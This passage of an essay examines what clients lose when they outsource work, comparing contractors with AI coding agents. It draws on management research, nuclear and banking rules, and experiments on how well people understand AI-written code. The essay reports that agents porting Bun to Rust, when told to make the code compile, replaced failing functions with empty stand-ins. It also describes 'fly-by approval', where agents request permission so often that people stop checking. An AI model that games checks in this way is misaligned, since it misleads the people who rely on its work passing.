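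| Making technology work | Fix urgent faults, including those that every supplier blames on another | Taking back |
| Leadership | Decide what the company's IT is for and how to organise it | All three |

Most of these people evaluate and supervise. Only the planners and the "fixers", Feeny and Willcocks's name for people who make technology work, have mainly technical jobs. There are too few of them to run a large company's systems. Feeny and Willcocks thought a company could safely buy most of its programming and computer operations from suppliers. A client that follows their advice should understand its suppliers' work fairly well, but it would have to hire a lot of people before it could take the work back.

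Feeny and Willcocks argued that a client should keep its own architecture planners, though several companies that had recently outsourced most of their IT assumed the supplier would do this planning. A company with no planners of its own can't tell whether its systems could meet a new demand, or whether newer technology would meet the old demands for less money. The supplier may know, but if it earns $10 million a year from running old machines, it has little reason to mention that new ones would cost the client $6 million.

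Feeny and Willcocks drew their list from three lines of research. The first used interviews at 61 organisations about the role of the head of IT. The second examined four skills that heads of IT kept mentioning, and the people who had them. The third was a survey of companies about outsourcing. Companies that saw IT as a source of new business had thought little about how to buy it, while those that had already outsourced most of their IT were preoccupied with managing suppliers. The list combines what the two groups wanted.

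The list therefore records what experienced managers believed they needed. It doesn't show that companies with all nine skills do better than companies with five. A follow-up, *Implementing Core IS Capabilities*, traced how three organisations applied the framework between 2000 and 2005. Two of them were already several years into large outsourcing contracts. The researchers found that omissions had caused problems, and stressed the need to keep enough architecture planning and "technical doing". Three cases are few, but the finding makes sense. A company notices at once if nobody is handling its contracts, whereas it may not notice that it lacks planners until it needs to change something.

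Keeping these people also costs money. In one case in the original research, it took more than fifty person-years just to reach a ten-year contract worth about $700 million. If a person-year cost $100,000, that would be about $5 million, or less than 1 per cent of the contract. One business unit of a defence company had 16 people working on contracts, six of them only on monitoring. Large clients can afford this, but the invented parcel company can't hire nine specialists. Feeny and Willcocks suggest that a small firm could bring in outsiders who work under its own managers, such as an independent architect with no ties to its supplier. One person can also do several of the jobs, though some combine badly. A contract facilitator wants to solve today's problem, while a contract monitor worries that the quick solution will set an expensive precedent.

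### Where do the next experts come from?

Nearly all of the nine jobs require a good understanding of technology. Even contract monitoring needs people with substantial IT experience. The best relationship builders had worked in IT as long as the outstanding technical specialists and did as well on technical aptitude tests. Many of the business thinkers and relationship builders had previously excelled at making technology work and moved on when their interests changed.

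This is a problem for the plan, because these people learned their skills by doing the kind of work the company now intends to outsource. The first team will probably be good, but fifteen years later its members will have retired, and the company will have no programmers of its own to replace them. It can hire experienced people from elsewhere, but they won't know its systems, and if every company in the industry has outsourced, most experienced people will work for suppliers.

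The first team may also get worse at its job. If it only manages contracts, it could stop learning, like the project managers whom Zirpoli and Becker observed, and after some years the client would be paying for a team that can no longer supervise the work. Feeny and Willcocks themselves asked whether such a small department would give each person enough scope to keep up the skill the company valued, and whether able people would get frustrated and leave, but they didn't have an answer.

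But some skills fade more slowly than others. The technical specialists in that study relied less on training in the latest products than on a general understanding of how technology works, which took a long time to acquire but applied to new products too. Ana, the parcel company's remaining programmer, may have forgotten the program's odd rules but still know when a supplier's excuse is nonsense. Her successor, who has never written a routing program, won't have that understanding. The objection is therefore strongest against a company that expects the arrangement to outlast the people who started it.

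The number of retained staff is also a poor measure of control. Ten people who read monthly reports cost about the same as ten who diagnose a difficult fault every week, but only the team that diagnoses faults is likely to be competent in ten years.

### Toyota buys parts it knows how to make

Toyota kept its engineers in practice by having them do a great deal of real design and production, including work that other carmakers bought. It still bought many of its components. Fine and Whitney (1996), in *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence*, report that the most successful Japanese carmakers designed and made as little as 30 per cent of the parts in their cars. Toyota chose its 30 per cent carefully. It designed and made virtually all its engines, and it designed all its transmissions but outsourced the manufacture of 70 per cent of them. It already had the knowledge to make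 transmissions and used the suppliers for extra capacity.

A client with such knowledge can help its supplier fix a design. One American car company made half shafts, which connect the transmission to the front wheels, for itself and for American and Japanese competitors. The American customer supplied basic requirements, such as the force the shaft had to transmit. The Japanese customer, which Fine and Whitney don't name, also supplied a detailed set of tests. If a design failed a test, the Japanese customer's engineers guided the supplier towards the answer, which they knew because they made similar shafts themselves.

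Fine and Whitney rank the skills a client might have. With the lowest, the client can find qualified bidders, write a specification, judge the bids and check that the delivered part is what it ordered. With higher skills, it can improve a bid, help the supplier with technical and production problems, and improve the part after delivery. With the highest, it can make the part itself. This ranking roughly matches the order of evaluating, supervising and taking back. Every client needs the lower skills, but Fiat's experience suggests that a client may not be able to keep the lower skills for long if it gives up all the higher ones.

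Toyota also made much of its own production equipment and wrote much of its own design software, while American carmakers bought most of both. Companies that built their own machines told the researchers this made them better buyers, because they could specify what they needed and judge a supplier's price. A Japanese engineer said, "You learn by trying, not by buying". When Toyota couldn't find a good enough supplier, it trained one, which in several cases took 20 years.

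Hewlett-Packard kept only part of the work in house for its Kittyhawk disk drive in the early 1990s. It set the requirements and designed the software that controlled the drive. Other companies designed the motor, disks and heads, and Citizen Watch assembled the product. Hewlett-Packard's people felt safe because they knew how to predict what customers would want in two years and turn that into specifications. Fine and Whitney asked what would stop Citizen from hiring the same suppliers and selling disk drives itself. The arrangement may have kept Hewlett-Packard able to evaluate the parts, but it also gave Citizen a good deal of experience making complete drives.

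The evidence for Toyota's approach is mostly that Toyota did well. Fine and Whitney, who relied on visits and interviews, call their own views "somewhat speculative". They admit that Toyota may have been missing chances to save money, and that Japanese companies sometimes built ordinary machines themselves. By 1994, when money was tight, Toyota was considering buying more of its equipment. But Japanese carmakers in general don't seem to have been loosening control. Ahmadjian and Lincoln (1997) concluded that they were rethinking what to make and buy, and were taking firmer control of some of their dealings with suppliers.

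Zirpoli and Becker point out that copying Toyota takes heavy spending on in-house research and development, so a firm that copied it properly would have to outsource much less. They hardly consider Toyota an example of outsourcing design. Copying Toyota is also no use to a firm that has lost its skills and cannot afford to rebuild them, which is why Fiat concentrated its own engineers on one car out of several.

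### Making some and buying the rest

Concurrent sourcing, in which a firm makes some of a good itself and buys the rest, is a less expensive way to keep people in practice. In *Why do firms both make and buy*, Parmigiani (2007) surveyed small manufacturers and found evidence that it is a distinct choice rather than a compromise between making and buying. If it were a compromise, a firm would do both when the reasons for making and for buying were about equally strong. Her results suggest that some firms have separate reasons for wanting both.

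In *How Do Plural-Sourcing Firms Make and Buy*, Sako, Chondrakis and Vaaler (2016) review possible reasons for a firm to do some work itself and outsource the rest. A firm that does some of the work knows enough to monitor the people who do the rest. It can also credibly threaten to take the rest back, and its staff and suppliers can learn from each other. They also studied how Fortune 500 companies divided patent filing and other legal work between their own lawyers and outside firms. Companies that concentrated their work on a few law firms generally sent out more of it, as did companies that stayed with the same firms for years. But companies that did both kept more of the work in house. Sako and colleagues interpret this as protection against relying too heavily on a few suppliers.

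So large companies appear to use in-house work as a kind of insurance, but it is less certain how well this protects them. *Concurrent sourcing, governance mechanisms, and performance outcomes in industrial value chains* (Heide, Kumar and Wathne, 2014) reports two studies of clothing manufacturers that examined whether controls on suppliers have different effects when the buyer also has its own production. Sako and colleagues cite it as evidence that combining in-house production with outside suppliers makes a buyer better at monitoring. However, Reitzig and Wagner's patent study found that keeping a matching share of each technology in house prevented only a small part of the loss.

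*How does concurrent sourcing affect performance* proposes that concurrent sourcing should help under several conditions, including when the quality of the work is uncertain, when the work is hard to separate from the firm's other work, and when both the firm and its suppliers have strong skills. These are predictions, not findings. If they are right, a firm should start concurrent sourcing while it still has good people, because it will benefit less once its own skills are weak.

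In the invented example of the parcel company, the supplier charges $300,000 a year for all the work, and an in-house team would cost $500,000. If the company does a fifth of the work itself and costs are proportional, it pays $340,000 a year in total, $40,000 more than if it outsourced everything. Suppose no other supplier will take on the program, and the company needs it for five more years. Without its own programmers, the company would have to spend $900,000 on rebuilding if it left, so the supplier could raise the company's yearly costs to $680,000 before leaving would save money. If keeping programmers cuts the rebuilding cost to $300,000, that limit falls to $560,000.

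| | Supplier charges its normal price | Supplier charges as much as it can |
|---|---|---|
| Outsource everything | $300,000 | $680,000 |
| Keep a fifth in house | $340,000 | $560,000 |

On these figures, keeping a fifth of the work in house is worthwhile if the company thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the supplier will charge as much as it can. The result depends heavily on how much the retained programmers would reduce the cost of rebuilding. They would reduce it much more if they had been working on the hard parts of the program than if they had spent five years making minor cosmetic changes.

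### The intelligent customer

Some clients aren't free to decide how much expertise to keep in house, because a wrong decision would harm other people. A nuclear operator can hire contractors to design a cooling system or dismantle a reactor, but it remains responsible for safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards require it to keep enough competence to specify what it is buying and judge whether the result is safe. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation calls an operator that can do this an "intelligent customer". Such an operator knows what work it needs and why it needs a contractor, supervises the work, and reviews the results technically before, during and after the contractor puts them into effect.

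The British guidance treats being an intelligent customer as a quality of the organisation, not of the individuals in particular posts. The parcel company would fail on that point however good Ana is, because it would stop being an intelligent customer the day she resigned. A British operator's site licence also requires it to keep adequate staff and to assess any reorganisation that could affect safety. The operator therefore has to consider, before people leave, what it will lose, which Canada's government failed to do with its pay advisers.

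Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland, shows why regulators care about what a client keeps in house. In May 1998 a digger cut through a cable and left part of the site without its normal power supply. Safety inspectors then audited the site and found that years of reorganisation and reliance on contractors had badly weakened its management and technical staff, leaving it poorly placed to carry out decommissioning, its main task. The operator still held the licence and was legally responsible for the site, but it had lost a good deal of the knowledge it needed to meet that responsibility.

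Dounreay is evidence that losing in-house expertise is dangerous, but only indirect evidence that requiring operators to keep it prevents accidents. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for a useful comparison of accident rates between sites with larger and smaller retained teams. The rule has an advantage over Feeny and Willcocks's list, because an inspector can visit the site and question the people who are supposed to understand the work. It is also expensive, since the operator pays for specialists whose work partly duplicates its contractors', and that expense is easier to justify for a reactor than for a payroll system.

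### Banks that must not become empty shells

Under the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing, a bank must not outsource so much that it becomes an "empty shell". Its board must still run the bank, and the bank must keep enough resources to oversee the outsourced work. The guidelines don't set a minimum number of staff or a standard for their skills, so a bank could probably comply with a team of contract managers whose technical knowledge was fading. In July 2025 the authority proposed replacing these guidelines with a version for services other than information and communication technology (ICT), because a newer law now covers ICT.

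The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It requires an exit strategy for every ICT service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its customers. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in house. Its exit plans must be "sufficiently tested", and the contract must give it an adequate transition period.

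In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, has had similar expectations since March 2022. It distinguishes a planned exit, such as a move to a cheaper supplier, from a "stressed" exit, such as one forced by the supplier's bankruptcy. JPMorgan Chase's departure from IBM was planned, and IBM had good reason to help. A bankrupt supplier may already have lost the people who know the system, so a plan that depends on their help may fail in a stressed exit, when the bank most needs it.

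These rules also apply to AI. A bank that buys an AI model as an ongoing service for a critical function needs an exit plan for it, as it would for a data centre. In December 2025 the German financial regulator, BaFin, published non-binding guidance on managing the ICT risks of AI under the European act.

### An exit plan that nobody has tried

The value of an exit plan depends on what counts as testing it. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines give the example of analysing the cost, people and time needed to move the service to another supplier, which a bank can do on paper. This analysis may reveal that the contract gives the bank no right to a usable copy of its data, or that the only alternative supplier has gone out of business. But it can't show that anyone outside the supplier is able to run the system, and the people who estimate how long the move would take may no longer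 know the system well enough to estimate accurately.

TSB, a British bank, had serious problems when it moved off the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, despite years of preparation. In April 2018 it moved about five million customers to a platform built by its new owner's IT company, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts, some for weeks. TSB had tested the platform, but an independent review later found that some of the most important tests had covered only one of the two data centres. In 2022 British regulators fined TSB £48.65 million for failures that included poor management of its outsourcing.

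Moving to a newly built platform is harder than moving to one that other banks already use, so TSB's experience may make the risk look greater than it usually is. It still suggests that an untested exit plan deserves little confidence, since TSB's plan failed even after a great deal of testing.

A full rehearsal would cost almost as much as leaving, so few clients will hold one, but a partial rehearsal can still be informative. A bank could restore last month's data on computers that its supplier doesn't control, and have its own staff process a day's payments without help. The parcel company could give another firm a copy of its routing program and pay it to make one small change. If the change took two weeks, the company's estimate of $400,000 for moving to a new supplier might be about right. If the other firm gave up after three months, the company would know that it had no realistic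 alternative, and could start fixing that while its supplier was still charging the normal price. Ana should work on the change too, because her contract work no longer gives her a reason to open the code.

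## How does an AI agent differ from a contractor as a supplier?

The parcel company could also give that small change to an AI agent, which might finish it before another firm had agreed on a price. Many companies already give agents much larger jobs, though most figures on how much work has moved to agents come from companies that sell AI.

### How much code agents write

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed figures. By May 2026, its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company counts only lines it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experiments.

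Figures for other companies are lower, and some are older. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI generated about 30 per cent of its code, and Salesforce has given a similar figure. Fortune also cites a study in *Science* of code on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. The study found that AI had written about 29 per cent of Python functions (short blocks of code) from the United States, and a smaller share in other countries.

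An agent's share of the code doesn't measure how much of people's former work it has taken over. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who added 100 lines a day in 2024 would have added 800 in 2026, with Claude writing at least 640 of them. The engineer could still have written up to 160 lines, more than before, so these numbers don't show that engineers write less code, although one employee hadn't written any for about five months. Agents also do jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that, by one engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years.

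Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But the company is still responsible for all 800 lines, and it reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

### "The same as if you have outsourced software"

In July 2026, 22 people at a software conference in Germany spent 90 minutes discussing how AI agents affect software architecture, the work of deciding how a system's parts fit together. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports that the group mostly saw AI as a junior colleague or a subcontractor. One participant said that using it was "the same as if you have outsourced software". The researchers think this view implies that firms may not need fundamentally new ways of managing agents, only more rigorous use of their existing management methods.

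The discussion is evidence only of how people see agents, and those views may be wrong. Of the 18 participants who filled in a questionnaire, 12 held academic posts, and five used AI tools only occasionally. Some participants also described agents behaving in ways that no subcontractor does. Leaving aside agents that act against their instructions, the comparison with a subcontractor fits some features of using agents much better than others.

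### Knowledge that no person may have

When a client hires a contractor, knowledge of the system moves from the client's staff to the supplier's. With an agent, general programming skill is in the model, which the AI company usually owns, while knowledge specific to the client is in the code and any accompanying notes. An agent can start each session with no memory of the last, so participants in the focus group gave their agents short records of what a team had decided and why. Some also wrote detailed plans before asking for any code, because one-line requests led the agent to make wrong assumptions.

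A contractor's engineers would have kept much of this in their heads. A client that uses agents has to write it down, and can then give the same notes to a different company's agent. The parcel company lacks this advantage, because only its supplier's staff know the reasons for hundreds of odd rules.

But when an agent does the work, a reason that nobody writes down is lost. Suppose Ana asks an agent to deal with complaints from the hospital, and it adds a rule that no van may use the hospital road before nine. If a contractor had written the rule, the company could phone the programmer and ask why she chose nine and not ten, but with an agent there may be nobody who knows the reason.

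Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, summarize two discussions among researchers and practitioners. They describe software that keeps working while the organisation gradually loses the knowledge to change, audit or extend it. They call this cognitive debt, meaning the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to. Some firms now keep their instructions to agents, and records of what the agents did, alongside the code. People can use these records to recover the reasons behind the code, but only by searching through them.

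### Nobody to hire back

An AI company has no employees who know the parcel company's program, so the parcel company can't hire its supplier's staff as JPMorgan Chase and General Motors did. It can't hire the model either, and the model may not be available for long. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave six months' notice in June 2026 that GPT-5 and several other models would stop working on 11 December in its API, the connection that other companies' software uses. GPT-5 was less than a year old when OpenAI gave notice. Versions that clients had trained further on their own examples were to stop on the same day, so those clients would lose all of that work at once, whereas a contractor's team loses its experienced people gradually. A client can avoid this by running an openly released model on its own computers, if it has people who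 can do that.

Losing a model is usually less serious than losing a team, however, because the replacement can read the same code and notes and is often more capable. A company can also give all its programming to agents without transferring any staff, whereas hundreds of Kodak's employees moved to IBM. For the first year or so, the company could take the work back by asking its programmers to write code again. This gets harder as they lose practice, and it stops being possible if the company lays them off.

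### Who is responsible for a mistake?

A contractor can agree to deliver a particular result and correct faults at its own expense. The focus group held that whoever uses an agent remains responsible for its output. One participant, speaking as a lawyer, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish". Roychoudhury and colleagues likewise expect programmers to be liable for code that agents write. But some of the architects doubted that anyone would accept one person being responsible for a huge system. They suggested that either the AI company pay for damage, as the maker of a self-driving car might, or the client employ enough people to oversee the system properly.

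A client that can't blame its supplier has a good reason to keep people who can check the work, but that may not be enough. Boeing was responsible for the 787 and still supervised its suppliers too little. Agents also make approval a less reliable check. Van Heesch and colleagues describe "fly-by approval", in which an agent asks for permission so often that people agree without thinking, as they do with cookie banners. A client would soon object to a contractor who asked for forty approvals a day.

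### Prices that change without a negotiation

Agents are much cheaper than contractors for many tasks, but most clients have no say in the price. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had been undercharging for its two newest models by mistake. Malik's *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage* reports that subscribers would now reach their usage limits 40 per cent faster on one model and 25 per cent faster on the other than a week earlier, but would still get more use than from the previous versions. Retiring a model can also raise the price. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text a client sends and two and a half times as much for the text it gets back. TecAdmin suggests trying a cheaper model first.

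A contractor with a fixed-price contract would normally have to wait until renewal to raise its price. However, an AI company has less power over its clients than the routing program's supplier has over the parcel company, because a competitor's agent could start reading the same code the next day.

### Explanations at any hour

A contractor's engineer may be too busy to explain a program, or may have reasons to be vague. Ana can ask an agent about any part of the routing program at any hour, and ask again if she doesn't follow the answer. Some members of the focus group used agents to work out the design of old systems, and Roychoudhury and colleagues report that developers increasingly rely on AI for this. An agent might list all the program's odd rules in an afternoon, which would have saved the parcel company a lot of trouble when its supplier doubled the price.

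However, the agent works from the code, not from memory of the decision. If the reason for a rule isn't in the code or the notes, the agent may make up a plausible one. Suppose it says the hospital rule is there to avoid rush-hour traffic, when the real reason was that vans had been blocking ambulances. The company might then drop the rule once a new bypass opens. The drivers could correct the mistake, but only if Ana is suspicious enough to ask them. Experiments could test whether people who rely on agents stay suspicious enough to check.

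### Many clients, few models

Contractors serve many clients, but the same few models now do work for a large part of the software industry. When OpenAI retires a model, every client that uses it has to switch by the same date. A mistake that a model tends to make could also turn up in thousands of programs. One architect gives the same requirements to several models and lets them criticize each other, which helps when they make different mistakes.

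The longer-term danger is a shortage of experienced programmers. A client that outsources its programming can later hire from companies that still do their own, but if most companies give the work to agents, fewer people anywhere will get the practice. Several AI companies compete, as the credit unions' suppliers did, so a client can probably replace one model with another, but it could still struggle to find experienced people to hire.

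### Half a million lines in 11 days

Agents may make it much cheaper to replace a program that nobody wants to maintain. The best-documented example is Bun, a tool for running and testing JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand. This was partly why Bun suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, prevents many of these mistakes automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate all 535,496 lines, so he would never have done it. In May 2026, agents translated the code in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices.

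Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the change, looked for faults. The first draft took about two days, and none of it ran, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. The agents then corrected about 16,000 errors and worked until the program passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Those tests didn't depend on Zig, so they could be used on the Rust version too.

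Anthropic has built Claude Code on the new version since June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the program. Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because Anthropic employs him and owns Bun, and he used a model that the company hadn't yet released. The year of work he uses for comparison is his own estimate.

If other clients can do something similar, suppliers will have less power over them. At the supplier's doubled price, a $900,000 rebuild of the parcel company's routing program would have taken nine years to pay for itself. If agents cut that cost to $200,000, it would take two years.

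But unlike a hollowed-out firm, Bun had a huge set of tests and it had Sumner, who knew the old program and read much of what the agents produced. When he asked the agents to make everything compile, meaning that the computer could turn the code into a program, they replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins, which compile because they do nothing. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions.

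The tests also missed some faults. The translation introduced 19 known ones, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, an agent had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. Ana's single monthly test would probably miss much more than Bun's million checks did.

The port is also weak evidence on whether people can understand a program that agents wrote. As Sumner points out, it is a close translation, so anyone who understood the Zig version can follow the Rust one. The team therefore kept an understanding it already had. Nobody read all of the million or so new lines in 11 days, which would take one person about 25 working weeks at 1,000 lines an hour. A harder test would be whether a programmer who had never seen Bun could learn it from the new code, or whether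 Sumner's team will still understand it after agents have reshaped it for several years.

### Delegation without a contract

Kodak had to sign a contract to outsource its computers, but a firm's use of agents can spread one task at a time. An engineer with a deadline might ask an agent to write some tests, then to fix a fault the next week, and by the end of the year to design a whole feature. Bettis, Bradley and Hamel worried about managers who outsourced in small steps, but the steps with agents are smaller, and managers may not know about them. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that a firm can become dependent through ordinary incentives because good output makes the firm's own capability seem intact. The paper is theoretical and has no new data.

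The architects' discussion shows that whether people keep their skills may depend heavily on individual habits. One participant kept some tasks away from AI for fear of losing the skill. Another asked, "Why would I do something that the thing can do itself?" Both could work for the same company, which would have no record of the skills it was losing. A British nuclear operator must assess what it will lose before it reorganises its staff. A firm can adopt agents without reorganising, so a similar rule might never apply.

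Agents can also replace conversations between colleagues, which contractors seldom do. Another participant said that people now ask the AI instead of each other, so they no longer pass on experience that way. An Anthropic employee called each small favour asked of Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". These are anecdotes, but if they are typical, agents may reduce what people learn even about work that the firm still does itself.

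### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

An AI company can also decide to stop serving a client. Cursor makes a code editor in which programmers can use models from several AI companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would end its contract to supply Cursor with models, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice it provided for, 76 days. OpenAI praised Cursor's team but said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other Elon Musk companies had broken them. It also refused to supply future models.

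Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said the company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", tbreak reports. But OpenAI also sells its own coding agent, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor as turning access to models into a competitive tool. European law offered little help, because its rules on switching cloud suppliers protect customers who choose to leave and don't cover those whose supplier drops them, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out.

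OpenAI eventually changed its mind. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* ("OpenAI Does an About-Turn"). On 2 December it announced a new agreement with stronger protections over how SpaceX could use its models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Under the agreement, Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would also get OpenAI's newest models. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms, and OpenAI hasn't explained its reversal.

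Cursor did not depend heavily on OpenAI's models. Its chief executive put them at roughly 5 per cent of user traffic, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*. Models from Anthropic and Google were still available, and programmers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts. A small firm that had built all its instructions and checks around one model would have found the 76 days much harder. Even that firm would have kept its code, and another company's agent could have worked on it. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a client can lose access to a model than that the loss would stop its work.

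Williamson's reasoning implies that a client's access may be less secure with an AI company than with a contractor. A contractor that loses a client also loses the value of what it has learned about that client. An AI company may have learned almost nothing about any particular client, which gives it less power to overcharge the client but also less reason to keep the client's business.

The table shows whether each difference makes a client's loss of in-house capability more or less serious than it would be with a contractor.

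| Feature | With a contractor | With an AI agent | Loss is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | In the supplier's staff | In the code and notes, or nowhere | Less serious with good notes, otherwise more |
| Taking the work back | The client may hire the supplier's staff | Nobody to hire, but the client's own staff can stay | Less serious at first, more serious later |
| Liability | The supplier can accept some of it | Mostly stays with the client | Uncertain |
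| Price and speed | Replacing a program is slow and expensive | Rewriting is cheap, but code arrives faster than people can review it | Less serious for replacing, more for supervising |
| Explanation | From people who may remember the reason | At any hour, but worked out from code and notes | Less serious for what the code does, more for why |
| Changing supplier | The new supplier must learn the system | Another agent can read the code at once | Less serious |
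| Shared dependence | Clients use many different suppliers | Many clients use the same few models | More serious |
| How it begins | With a decision and a contract | Task by task | More serious |
| How it ends | Both sides usually lose by ending it | The supplier can retire or withdraw the model | More serious |

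## Do people who delegate to AI lose the ability to check its work?

A firm that gives its programming to agents may lose in-house capability even if it keeps its programmers, because they now spend much of their time requesting and approving code. In the three largest experiments on this way of working, people who relied on AI understood less afterwards, though how much less depended on how they used it.

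Losing the ability to check work can mean several things, and a firm would have to deal with each differently. Suppose the invented parcel company hires a recent graduate, Ben, who has an agent write everything. Ben may never learn to program well. Ana, who already programs well, may get worse after years without practice. Even if her skill never fades, she won't know the routing program if an agent wrote it while she was busy with something else. The company could hire an experienced programmer if Ben or Ana lacked the skill, but no new hire would already know its routing program.

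The experiments provide a fair amount of evidence about Ben's problem and about unfamiliar programs, but very little about the gradual loss of skill that Fiat's engineers suffered.

### Finding faults in code you asked for

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small programming jobs, such as converting a percentage into a grade. Each person wrote one program alone and one with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers rotated the jobs so that an easy one wouldn't favour either way of working. They then planted four faults in each program the person had produced, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and five in a finished version of the third. The participants, who thought the study was about code quality and speed, had to find the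 faults.

| | Own code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Modelled time per fault | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| False alarms, as a share of everything marked | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Found faults that people put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | Not applicable |

The times come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and jobs. The raw averages were longer and further apart, at 37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds.

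People knew their AI-assisted code much better than unseen code, but not quite as well as code they wrote themselves. The second difference is less certain. They spent an estimated 22 per cent less time per fault on their own code than on their AI-assisted code, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 38 per cent.

Coding took 14.5 minutes with the AI and 24.7 without it, and searching the AI-assisted code for faults took only half a minute longer. But participants missed 20 per cent of the faults in AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5 per cent in code they wrote themselves. A single fault that reaches customers can easily cost more than the ten minutes saved are worth.

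Some of this difference is probably memory rather than understanding. Somebody who typed "90" a few minutes ago may notice that it now reads "80" without thinking about what the program does. Because the experiment took place in one session, we can't tell how much of the difference would remain after six months. People might forget both programs equally, or they might keep a better grasp of the one they worked out themselves.

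The gap could also be larger in real work. Each job involved a single method, which is a short block of code, and several participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the program. The researchers used a fairly small AI model that ran on their own computers. In their trials, it never solved the grading job on the first attempt from the description alone, so participants often had to step in and may have learned something by doing so. With a current agent, they would have had less reason to step in. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model might write code closer to what people expect, which would make it easier to understand.

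Worryingly for anyone who relies on people to check AI's work, screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how participants tested the two kinds of code, although they had more time left over when the AI did the writing. Ten of the 33 people interviewed admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One described his approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

### Students who didn't recognise their own code

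The AI in that experiment was a chatbot, so people still had to move its code into their programs, whereas an agent edits the program itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses, with a larger board and two moves per turn. Half worked with an agent. The others had a chatbot that gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code or adapt it themselves. This experiment compares two ways of using AI and had no group working without it.

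Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements than those who used the chatbot. Both groups then answered questions about their own code without looking at it. In one kind of question, they had to pick out their own code from two snippets that did the same job. The chatbot group got 96 per cent of these right and the agent group got 59 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

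The agent group also did worse when asked what a piece of their code was for (63 per cent against 86). But both groups scored around 75 per cent on questions about what would happen to the page if a line changed, which is arguably the most useful knowledge for somebody who has to approve a change. The questions may have been too easy to show a difference, or people may learn how a program behaves by using it, even if they can't recognise the code.

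The students then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did no worse. They started with better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This suggests that agents can leave behind code that people can work on, though the additions were small and the students made them within minutes of finishing the page.

Managers who judge staff by what they deliver may also miss differences in understanding when the work is done with an agent. Students who had scored higher on a web programming test built better pages with the chatbot, but nearly all students built good pages with the agent, whatever their score. The stronger programmers still understood their agent-built pages better, though this couldn't be seen from the pages themselves.

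Hardly anyone in either experiment expected a test of understanding, which may have made the losses look larger than they would be at work. Oertel and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, in which people who handed part of a task to a tool did better at the time but remembered less. The memory loss almost vanished when people knew that a memory test was coming. A programmer who will have to fix the program if it fails at night has a similar reason to pay attention.

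### Learning a tool with AI at hand

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a problem closer to Ben's. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

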